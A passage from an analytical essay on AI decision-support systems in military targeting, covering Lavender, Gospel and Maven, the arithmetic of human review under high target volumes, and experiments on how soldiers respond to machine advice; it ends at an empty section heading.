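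Senior commanders were also poorly placed to correct this. According to the *Post*, the intelligence reports they received did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. A commander who wanted stronger confirmation for Lavender's suggestions would first have had to identify them.

Much of this remains unverified. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used such tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. No public record shows the thresholds, how staff carried out the sample check, or how many strikes relied on Lavender alone. RUSI found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Readers also cannot tell whether some of the same people spoke to both *+972* and the *Post*, because both protect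 their sources. If so, the agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were separate.

### Whether the law should name a number

If officers are going to use a threshold anyway, an army could make it official. It could state, for example, that nobody may be attacked unless the probability that he is a lawful target is at least 95%. Outsiders could then inspect the standard. Two officers who both say they have no substantial doubt may mean very different things, but investigators could compare their decisions with a fixed number, and a superior could not quietly lower it when targets were scarce.

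A number would also expose the value judgment behind it. Suppose that a correct attack has a benefit B, a mistaken one has a cost C, and p is the probability that the person is a fighter. Considering nothing else, an attack does more good than harm on average only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

An army that regards killing a civilian as nine times as bad as letting a fighter go should therefore set its threshold at 90%. If it uses 70%, it is treating a civilian's death as only about 2.3 times as bad. Commanders should have to state this ratio, because few would want to defend it in public. The formula is useful only for exposing assumptions. It ignores the target's family and neighbours, and the rule of distinction does not permit an army to attack a civilian because the exchange looks favourable.

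A man may also be given a high probability when there is little evidence about him in particular. Suppose 90 of the 100 men on a list are fighters. An army that attacks all 100 knows that it will attack ten men who are not fighters. The 90% is the share of fighters on the list, so every man on it has the same 90%, whether his own file is damning or almost empty.

A score is more specific than this, because the software calculates it from the man's own records. But the repairer's records, with their many phones and several contacts who are fighters, would look much the same whether he was fighting or only repairing phones. An officer needs evidence that would probably have looked different if the accusation were false. Video of the man firing a rocket, for example, would be very unlikely to exist if he were only a repairer.

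All evidence is fallible, and courts and armies rely on informants who are wrong one time in ten. But an officer can ask an informant how he knows, whether he saw the suspect himself and whether he owes the suspect money. The answers may show that the informant is wrong this time. An average error rate can help an army decide whether a tool is good enough to use at all, but it doesn't show which of the tool's answers are wrong. The officer who said that mistakes were treated statistically was using the average rate to judge individual answers.

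A fixed threshold also fits badly with the duty to verify, because it can give officers a reason to stop looking. Suppose the threshold is 95%, the repairer scores 96%, and a two-minute search would turn up his shop. Article 57 still requires the search if it is feasible, which depends on the time and staff available. Public figures allow a rough estimate for Gaza. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 hours at an hour each. The *Post* reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli target centre around the clock. If all of them had worked on the list, an hour per name would have meant about 123 hours of work for each soldier, or roughly ten twelve-hour shifts. Many of them surely had other duties, and some names would have needed much longer than an hour. Even so, there was probably time to check people properly if the attacks were delayed.

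A minimum score could therefore rule out attacks based on weak evidence, provided that the scores were calibrated and officers still had to do whatever further checking they could. But if the score alone were enough to permit an attack, the replacement of human judgment that critics fear would become official policy.

### The case for scores over suspicion

The best defence of scores is that unaided human suspicion can be worse. B., who gave *+972* some of its most damaging testimony, also said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and other officers described a mood of revenge. In that mood, a soldier may take any young man with a phone for a fighter. Software gives the same records the same score however angry its user is. Its designers can test it on past cases, and an army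 can raise the threshold everywhere at once, which is much easier than changing the attitudes of several hundred frightened or grieving people.

This is a serious argument, and objections that compare Lavender with an ideal analyst do not address it. RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts' decisions much more accurate by combining intelligence into a rigorous picture of a potential target.

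Equal treatment depends on a stable threshold, and B. said that his unit lowered it to find more targets. Software also repeats its mistakes. A prejudiced officer may wrongly suspect one phone repairer, but a model that counts frequent changes of phone as a sign of guilt will raise the score of every repairer in the city. Removing anger does not necessarily lead to restraint either, because an officer who feels less hatred may also hesitate less. "The machine did it coldly," B. said. "And that made it easier."

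An army could keep much of the benefit of scores without using them to justify attacks. If a grieving officer nominated someone with a very low score, the system could block the nomination until a second analyst had reviewed it. A high score would justify only an investigation. This would use the software's consistency to counter human prejudice while respecting the presumption of civilian status, although it would produce fewer targets.

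The IDF could test whether Lavender was more reliable than the officers whose work it took over. It could give analysts and the software the same old files, without the outcomes, and compare their answers with what the IDF later learned about each person. It has not published such a test. The closest public evidence is about a different tool, which processed Arabic. Two of the *Post*'s sources said an internal audit found that tool less accurate than a human officer would have been.

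## How speed and the number of targets change the decision

The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each junior target from Lavender had superiors shouting for more. Armed forces wanted faster targeting long before they had such software, and some of their reasons are good.

### Why armed forces want speed

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a loop in which each side observes the situation, orients itself (works out what it has seen), decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent finishes reacting to the previous change. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that militaries presume AI will speed up and improve this loop.

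Suppose a crew drives a missile launcher out of a tunnel, fires and drives back within twenty minutes. Staff who need an hour to identify the launcher and assign an aircraft will be too late to hit it. If they need only ten minutes, they may prevent the next launch and save the people it would have killed. According to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Iranian launches fell sharply after the first four days of the 2026 war, while US and Israeli forces were attacking launchers and missile stocks. Launches may also have fallen because Iran was saving its missiles.

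War on the Rocks describes a harder case. Intelligence has located an enemy commander who is responsible for many deaths and is about to leave for an unknown destination. A strike would be lawful, but he is in contact with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end those talks. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Software can bring the case to both advisers sooner, but it can't shorten the policy adviser's work much, because no rule settles whether to strike.

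In both cases, speed matters because a particular opportunity will pass. But a goal for the overall rate of decisions makes speed part of what counts as a good decision even for a target that cannot move, such as a bridge. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders have such a goal. They hope firing units will make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, which includes both choosing and dismissing targets.

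An officer who rejects a target therefore adds as much to the decision rate as one who approves it, which is sensible. But an officer who asks for another day of surveillance lowers the rate by postponing a decision, even though the duty to verify may require that delay. A headquarters can count its decisions the same evening, but it may learn months later, or never, that one of them was wrong. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that when commanders associate success with the speed and scale of targeting, human judgment risks becoming a procedure that officers complete without much reflection.

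### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco also claims that 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. She and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system. The exercises progress from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco concludes that the corps performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

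Probasco does not report how often either group chose the wrong target. Her paper is about how the Army developed the software, and she deliberately left out operational details. Practice targets also do not hide among civilians or change phones. The count of 20 leaves out people whose work the cell depended on, including staff at the 21 or more software companies that took part. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, and the evidence is unsurprisingly strongest on efficiency.

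In a more encouraging example of human judgment from the interviews, soldiers noticed that a detection algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They knew the tool well enough to see that something was wrong. They also had engineers nearby and time to consult them, which troops in the middle of a war may not have.

### Gospel and the supply of targets

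Gospel, the Israeli system that recommends buildings and other structures for attack, is the usual example of software that increased the supply of targets. The most quoted figures come from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023. In an interview for Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 war a "machine" at the military's Targeting Directorate produced 100 new ones a day, and the military attacked half of them. Kochavi did not name the machine, but The Jewish Press (2024) identifies it as Gospel.

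This comparison probably exaggerates the gain. A hundred targets a day is 730 times as fast as 50 a year. In an earlier speech reported by JNS, a news agency, Kochavi claimed only that the military now produced a year's targets in a month or two, which is six to twelve times as fast. Fifty a year also cannot have been Israel's whole supply. According to Levitt's *Israeli Air Force Re-Organization Aims for Expanded Capacity*, Israel struck 1,500 targets in Gaza in eight days in November 2012, which would have taken thirty years to produce at that rate. Fighting also reveals targets, since a rocket crew gives away its position when it fires. A day of war will therefore yield more targets than a day of peace, whatever method the analysts use.

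In the war that began in October 2023, the directorate started with several thousand targets in Gaza and produced about 150 more a day, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. By 1 November, Israel had announced strikes on 11,000 targets. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, calculates in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that this was about 478 a day. Even if the directorate produced 150 a day from the start, its new targets would have covered less than a third of the attacks. The rest must have come from the stockpile or from other units.

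Gospel presumably mattered more as the air force used up its stockpile of targets. Airwars cites a finding by *+972* that before October 2023, the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 targets a day. The Jewish Press reports that Gospel prevented this from happening again by generating hundreds of additional targets, which helped sustain the bombing. The software met an existing demand. Levitt describes a plan, drawn up after the 2012 war, to increase tenfold the number of targets the air force could hit.

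### The opening of the war with Iran

US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran. Al-Monitor (2026) assumes that Maven was central to the pace of the campaign, but notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system performed.

Much of the target list existed before the war. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Pentagon briefing that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning, and that the opening salvos hit "hundreds of preplanned targets" (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, an official account of the briefing). CSIS likewise reports that US forces were working through a list their regional command had long kept. The *Washington Post*'s report that Maven generated hundreds of possible targets before the attack is compatible with this,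 because planners may have used Maven to extend or update the list. But because much of the list already existed, the number of targets struck on the first day is a poor measure of how fast anyone chose them.

After the tenth day, the US pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes this to the need to maintain aircraft and rest crews. It also thinks staff probably added targets more slowly after exhausting the original list, because they had to identify, validate and prepare each new one. If so, new targets still required slow work even with Maven.

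The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total for the first 13 days that can be roughly compared with those of other campaigns.

| Campaign | Targets reported struck | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, November 2012 (8 days) | 1,500 | 188 | Levitt |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | just over 3,000 | about 17 | Airwars |
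| Israel in Gaza, October 2023 (23 days) | 11,000 | 478 | Airwars |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 (52 days) | over 1,000 | about 20 | Airwars |
| United States in Iran, 2026 (13 days) | about 6,000 | about 460 | U.S. Department of Defense |

Software is only one of many differences between these campaigns. Iran had far more fixed military sites than Islamic State, and armed forces do not all count targets in the same way. Airwars also warns against comparing targets with strikes or bombs, since a target may be hit by several strikes, each of which may involve several bombs. Israel averaged 188 targets a day in 2012, years before it set up the directorate that Kochavi praised, so a high pace alone does not show that AI was responsible.

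### The arithmetic of review

*War on the Rocks* divides the first 24 hours in Iran by 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That would be correct if a single officer had made all the decisions that day, one after another. In practice several people can review files at once, and they can start months before the attack. It is more useful to count the minutes that reviewers have available:

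minutes per nomination = reviewers on duty × 1,440 ÷ nominations per day

Suppose a headquarters keeps 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes 60 people in eight-hour shifts. This provides 28,800 reviewer-minutes a day (20 × 1,440). If software nominates 1,000 targets a day, reviewers can spend an average of 28.8 minutes on each, but only 2.9 minutes if it nominates 10,000.

These figures overstate the time available because they assume that nobody takes a break or discusses a case with a colleague. If only two of the 20 reviewers are lawyers, legal review gets 2.9 minutes per target at 1,000 nominations a day, however much time the others have. At the rate the Army hopes for, 1,000 decisions an hour, a 20-person cell would have 1.2 minutes of one person's time for each decision. That may be plenty of time to dismiss a tractor that the software has mistaken for a tank, but it is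 very little time to determine who lives in a house.

Now suppose that a proper review takes 30 minutes. Twenty reviewers can complete 960 a day, so 10,000 nominations a day would leave another 9,040 files unopened every day. The headquarters could hire more reviewers, but it would need 209 on duty at all times, or over 600 people in total. It could let the backlog grow, but many files would be out of date before anyone opened them. It could have software pick the 960 most important files. This would protect the people in the other files as long as nobody attacked without a review, but the software's selection would determine which targets an officer considers. Or it could cut each review to 2.9 minutes so that the same twenty reviewers could get through all 10,000 files.

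When there are too few reviewers, shortening each review is tempting because it hides the shortage. The attacks can still go ahead, and an officer's approval looks the same on the record whether he studied the file or glanced at it. By contrast, everyone notices a shortage of aircraft because some attacks do not happen.

When nominations increase and reviewers catch a smaller share of the mistakes because they have less time for each one, mistaken approvals grow faster than nominations. Suppose that one nomination in ten is wrong, that a 29-minute review catches 90% of the mistakes, and that a three-minute review catches 30%. These catch rates are invented. With 1,000 nominations and 29 minutes for each, reviewers miss 10 of the 100 mistakes. With 10,000 nominations and three minutes for each, they miss 700 of the 1,000 mistakes, so a tenfold rise in nominations produces a seventyfold rise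 in mistaken approvals. If staff obtained the extra nominations by lowering a threshold, more than one in ten would probably be wrong.

Reviewers can spend far more time on targets prepared before a war. Twenty reviewers who spent 90 days on 1,000 targets would have about 43 hours for each. But the information about these targets can become outdated, as apparently happened with the school in Minab, so someone has to check shortly before an attack that a building still matches its file. If a campaign opens with 1,000 strikes in a day, those checks are all due at about the same time, and 20 reviewers again have less than half an hour for each target.

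In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer writes that seeing farther and hitting faster greatly increases the information that military organisations have to process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want the US military to use more of this software, add that AI speeds up some steps more than others. They fear that leaders who see how quickly AI moves information will underestimate the people and time that difficult judgments still need.

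### What the law permits and what armies can do

The number of targets would matter even if reviewers caught every mistake, because IHL does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) sets out an argument he developed with fellow international law scholar Yuval Shany. Armies have usually left many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or attack them all, so actual destruction stayed well below the legal maximum. Decision-support systems let armies find and attack more of these targets, which brings destruction closer to that maximum.

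Shereshevsky imagines analysts who identify 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If the army attacks every target, and each attack is lawful and kills two civilians, the analysts' targets lead to 200 civilian deaths in a year and the system's lead to 36,500. The army could still have complied with the rule of proportionality, because that rule applies to each attack and not to the year's total.

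Shereshevsky acknowledges that no empirical findings support this theoretical argument. He expects the effect to be worst where the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical restraint is weak there and limited capacity may be the main restraint left. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also object to autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the rules of war better than people do. They greatly value a person's ability to choose not to use force when the law would allow it.

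Their main proposal is a stricter rule of proportionality for attacks that rely on a DSS. The law could presume that such an attack is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or could allow such attacks only against high-value targets. They have also considered limits on military AI, including software with built-in restraint, and changes to the law on when states may go to war. Shereshevsky accepts that a high-value target would be hard to define and that a fixed limit could encourage the defending side to place more of its fighters among civilians.

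Another weakness of the proposal is that two attacks on the same building, with the same expected harm, would fall under different rules depending on whether software had helped to find it. Armies would have a reason to leave the origin of a target out of their reports, as the Israeli military reportedly did already. It might be easier to enforce a limit on headquarters that forbids staff to propose more targets in a day than the reviewers on duty can examine properly. This would not restrain a state willing to hire several hundred reviewers, but it would at least prevent three-minute reviews.

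### Whether armies would destroy as much without the software

Shereshevsky leaves open whether removing DSS would make much difference in a war between bitter enemies, who might attack as widely as their human staff allowed. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, which summarizes reporting by the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea, offers some evidence that it might not. According to Barnea's unnamed sources, the military's chief of staff told Benjamin Netanyahu on 9 October 2023 that it was bombing 1,500 targets a day. Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the military lacked the intelligence for so many strikes, he reportedly replied, "I'm not interested in targets", and told it to take down houses.

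This account is second-hand, and 1,500 a day is about three times the average that Airwars derived from official figures. If the account is accurate, it supports the objection, since a leader who is not interested in targets does not need software to find them. But it also supports Shereshevsky, because the military gave a lack of intelligence as its reason for not bombing more, and a system that supplied 5,000 nominations a day would have removed that reason.

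Such a system is probably most useful to a government that wants to destroy a great deal and still claim that every target was lawful. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* describes a worrying trend of using international humanitarian law, which exists to protect people, to justify destruction. It warns that decision-support systems, marketed for their accuracy and speed, may give this practice a new appearance of protection.

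The effect of extra nominations also depends on whether a force is short of targets or of the means to strike them. When planners have more approved targets than aircraft, as US planners often do, extra nominations need not lead to more attacks, and may help planners choose targets that matter more or endanger fewer civilians. In Gaza, where the Israeli air force had previously run out of targets, more nominations could mean more bombing, though other limits remained, such as the supply of bombs.

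These other limits can also change during a war. Early in the Iran campaign, US forces relied on long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. Once they had weakened Iran's air defences, their aircraft could drop bombs costing less than $100,000. CSIS reports that the campaign intensified between the seventh and tenth days, as US forces switched to these bombs. The shortage of expensive missiles had probably held the pace down until then, and targeting software did not remove that limit.

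### When saved time goes into checking

An army that finds targets faster can use the time it saves to check each target for longer or to attack more of them. Suppose that 20 analysts are on duty around the clock, and each spends 50 minutes finding a target and 10 minutes checking it, so that together they complete 480 a day. If software cuts the search to five minutes, they can still complete 480 a day and spend 55 minutes checking each target, more than five times as long as before. If they still spend only 10 minutes checking, they can complete 1,920 a day, four times as many as before.

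In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's study of ammunition deliveries, staff could use the time saved either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. In their account of air planning, planners currently close the target list 36 hours before an attack because a late addition forces changes throughout the schedule. Planners also need 12 to 18 hours to match aircraft to targets, which software might reduce to a few hours, including human review. If faster planning let a headquarters close its list 12 hours before the attack, staff would have another 24 hours to watch a doubtful site before deciding whether to target it.

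How a headquarters uses the time saved by a faster search depends largely on how its commander decides that there are enough targets. A commander who wants to stop an armoured column may need to destroy twelve bridges. Once staff have found the twelve, they can spend the remaining time checking them, because destroying a bridge that the column can't use would not help. If the commander wants 500 targets a day, staff can always use the time to find more targets instead. Fleeting targets are an exception, because nobody can spend an hour checking a launcher that will be gone in ten minutes, however efficient the search was.

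*War on the Rocks* is fairly optimistic about this choice. It argues that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at the speed AI allows, but that software could also improve oversight by, for example, finding relevant precedents and warning of objections from allies. Commanders should want such help, because a wrong decision could end their careers and possibly put them in prison. The same article concedes that questioning a system's reasoning can use up the time the system saved. Software can also take over only part of the review. *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that a system's output may inform the decision whether a person is a lawful target but must not replace human judgment.

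The reports from Gaza are discouraging. Lavender made finding suspects much less work, but the Israeli military reportedly halved the number of human sources it required rather than using the time saved to confirm each suspect more thoroughly. The fear of punishment that *War on the Rocks* relies on seems to have had little effect, perhaps because a mistake in a three-minute review is rarely discovered.

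An armed force could monitor its own reviewers by recording how long they spend on each nomination and what share they reject. A falling rejection rate on busy days would be a warning, although it could also mean that the software had improved. To tell the difference, the force could plant files with known mistakes among the real ones, with a safeguard to prevent them from leading to an attack, and count how many the reviewers caught as nominations increased.

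## How people respond to machine advice in experiments

In laboratory experiments, psychologists give people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and count how often people follow it. The few experiments with soldiers are recent, and their results so far are less alarming than the reports from Gaza.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, which is called an error of commission, or to do nothing when they should act. An officer would make an error of commission by approving the phone repairer because his score is 0.71, despite a report in his file that he refused to join an armed group.

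An error of omission occurs when a system gives no alert and a person fails to act as a result. Suppose that targeting software warns staff when a target is close to a hospital. Staff who are used to the warnings may take the lack of one to mean that no hospital is near, when there is a new field clinic nearby that nobody has entered in the database. The outdated record that apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab would have posed the same danger if staff relied on the system to flag protected sites.

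Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject machine advice more than its reliability warrants. Air defence crews have made fatal mistakes both by accepting a system's output and by acting against it.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The jet did not answer an electronic identification signal, and the Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a missile, and its unit shot the jet down, killing the pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Army had run Patriot largely automatically and trained operators to trust the software. Misplaced trust was only part of the cause, and the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss also blamed the firing rules, the Patriot crew's training and the jet's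 identification equipment.

In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. But the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while men in the control room reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. They may not have realised that they were contradicting the system. A clearer screen can help prevent misreading under stress, but it does little when people read the screen correctly and don't believe it.

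Telling crews to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it probably would not have saved the airliner. Crews need to tell good advice from bad, and experiments can test whether people can do this because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in an identical experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Horowitz and Kahn had run that experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published it in 2024.

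Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to be sure of the right answer. In some of the harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden.

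Participants first gave their own answer and then, in most rounds, received a suggestion that they could accept or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described this adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and whether the suggestion was right. To measure automation bias and algorithm aversion, they looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice.

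| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice when they received it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it, because they are shares of all the rounds in the table, including the half or so in which the advice was right. The rates in the bottom row are roughly twice as high because they come from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap, so the gap between the groups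 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cadets who received wrong advice followed it about one time in twelve. This is a good result for people who had only a few seconds to look at a picture, and it is evidence against the view that soldiers automatically do what a computer suggests.

### What the figure for rejected advice includes

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But the 44.4% in the table, which seems to show that cadets turned down correct advice very often, almost certainly includes many who agreed with the advice from the start and so had no reason to change their answer.

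The table has 516 rounds, too many for it to be limited to those in which the AI's advice contradicted the cadet. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and AI advice came up in four of the nine possible conditions, so about 524 rounds should have included it (236 × 5 × 4/9). The advice would have contradicted the cadet in far fewer.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, cadets kept their answer in 229 of those roughly 258 rounds and changed it in 29. They had identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice. At that rate, they would already have agreed with the correct advice in about 199 rounds. The advice would have corrected them in the other 59, and they would have accepted about half of these corrections. The same calculation for the public, who got 52% right during practice, gives 78 accepted corrections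 out of about 382, or one in five.

These estimates are crude, since the practice rounds had no time limit and people may have improved afterwards. Still, the cadets may have been much better than the public at both resisting wrong advice and accepting correct advice, even though the figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are nearly identical. According to the paper, its measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

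### Why the cadets did better

The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more discerning, but say they cannot prove it. Their attitude survey is consistent with this. Cadets were more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses of AI, but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

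This explanation has less support in the model. People's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, had no detectable effect on how often they followed wrong advice. Greater knowledge of AI does not seem, by itself, to explain why the cadets were protected.

The cadets were also better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. But the model does not account for other differences between the groups. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries and answered three years earlier. The cadets had also volunteered, for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half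 of those invited finished the survey.

Cadets changed their answers about as often when advised by a human analyst (6.1%) as when advised by an algorithm (6.5%). This suggests that the experiment mainly measured how cadets respond to advice in general. If so, replacing a human adviser with software would change little in a task like this, as long as both were wrong equally often.

The cadets did respond to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and giving more weight to a tested system is sensible. In this experiment, though, the description of the adviser was no guide to its accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random in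 both cases. Cadets who believed the description were relying on someone else's claim about the system. Israeli officers were in a similar position when the army told them that a sample check had found Lavender 90% accurate. Training people to respect test results will only protect civilians if the results are honestly reported and still apply.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

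*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to the decision to approve an air strike than experiments in which people identify aircraft in pictures. The researchers built a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they asked whether people would defer more to AI because it seems objective, or less because they worry about its limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

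Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the decision support system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias. Legal scholars have claimed that officers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations, and he criticises them for repeating this until it sounds like established fact. He also warns that the finding comes from a single study with clear limitations.

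His account gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so people may have turned down one more strike in fifty or one more in five. The two experiments also measured different things. The West Point researchers counted how often people followed wrong advice. The Israeli study compared approval of AI intelligence with approval of human intelligence, and people could prefer human intelligence while still trusting both far too much.

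Suppose that only half the strikes in a set of scenarios deserve approval, and that participants approve 80% of those based on intelligence from human officers and 70% of those based on intelligence from AI. They trust the AI less than the officers, yet they still approve many more of its strikes than they should. But if the AI were more accurate than the officers, distrusting it would mean approving strikes on worse information. Researchers therefore need to know how accurate each source is to tell whether participants trust the AI too much or too little.

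People were warier of AI when more civilians were at risk, which is reassuring. But the rule of distinction protects the target as well as the people around him. If the phone repairer drives alone on an empty road, a strike on his car may involve little expected harm to anyone else, but it would still kill a civilian. The low expected harm gives an officer no extra reason to question the software, even though the case for the strike depends entirely on whether the software has identified him correctly.

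The human approver also brings his own feelings to the decision. Schneier (2026) reproduces the article's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a post on his security blog, and a reader summarises some of the other results in a comment. According to the reader, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, it weakens the argument that software protects civilians from soldiers' anger, because even a system that scores everyone consistently passes its nominations to a person who may be angry.

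### When people can see for themselves

By contrast, a study published by the Australian Army found that AI labels made no significant difference to whether people decided to shoot (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*).

The participants were trainee officers, 54 in a first round in August 2024 and 27 others in a second round the next month. Each played a gunner who controlled a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Participants watched filmed scenes on a screen in which a stranger appeared, and had to decide whether and when to shoot. They were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and were told in the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

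The researchers filmed two series of clips. In one, a stranger wore civilian or military clothes and carried a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a phone or a gun. Each scene had versions with a correct AI label, a wrong one or none. If people deferred to the labels, they should have made more wrong decisions with a wrong label than with none, and fewer with a correct one.

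The study had only 81 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect. It suggests that a wrong label has no large influence when people can plainly see that someone is holding a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations like this, where people trust their own eyes. They think some of the ethical worry about such labels is premature, and some of the hope that labels will improve decisions may also be unfounded.

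The West Point measure has the same limit, because it uses only the rounds in which participants could see the right answer. Nominations from a system like Lavender are harder to check because no picture shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. To find out, an officer has to work through records that the software has already interpreted. People presumably rely on a system most when its output is hard to check, which is where these two experiments provide the least evidence.

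### What officers say they trust

Cadets and trainees have little experience of war. Four of the 81 Australians reported having been in combat, and 68 had played computer games that involve shooting. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer to consequential military decisions. Most were aged 36 to 55.

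Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers developed to learn which product features people care about. Each officer read nine short descriptions of a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology. Each description combined nine features at random, including the technology's purpose and precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian deaths and the rules governing its use. The officers rated how much they trusted the technology in each description. Because the combinations were random, Lushenko could isolate the effect of one feature by comparing the average rating of descriptions that included it with the average rating of those that did not.

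In the survey, officers' average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control and when international rules applied. Lushenko sees these results as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

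The survey is evidence that officers draw distinctions when asked to. It is less clear what they would do with a recommendation on the screen, since the survey gave them no advice to accept or reject. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve the use of technologies they don't trust. In his commentary *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members on the whole questioned the merits of teaming people with machines in a hypothetical war with a powerful adversary.

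An officer may therefore doubt a system and use it anyway, perhaps because his superiors have adopted it or because he has no time for anything else. B., the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's junior targets, could have approved its nominations without thinking highly of the software. A survey that finds healthy scepticism among officers does not show that it affects what they approve.

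### Whether explanations improve judgment

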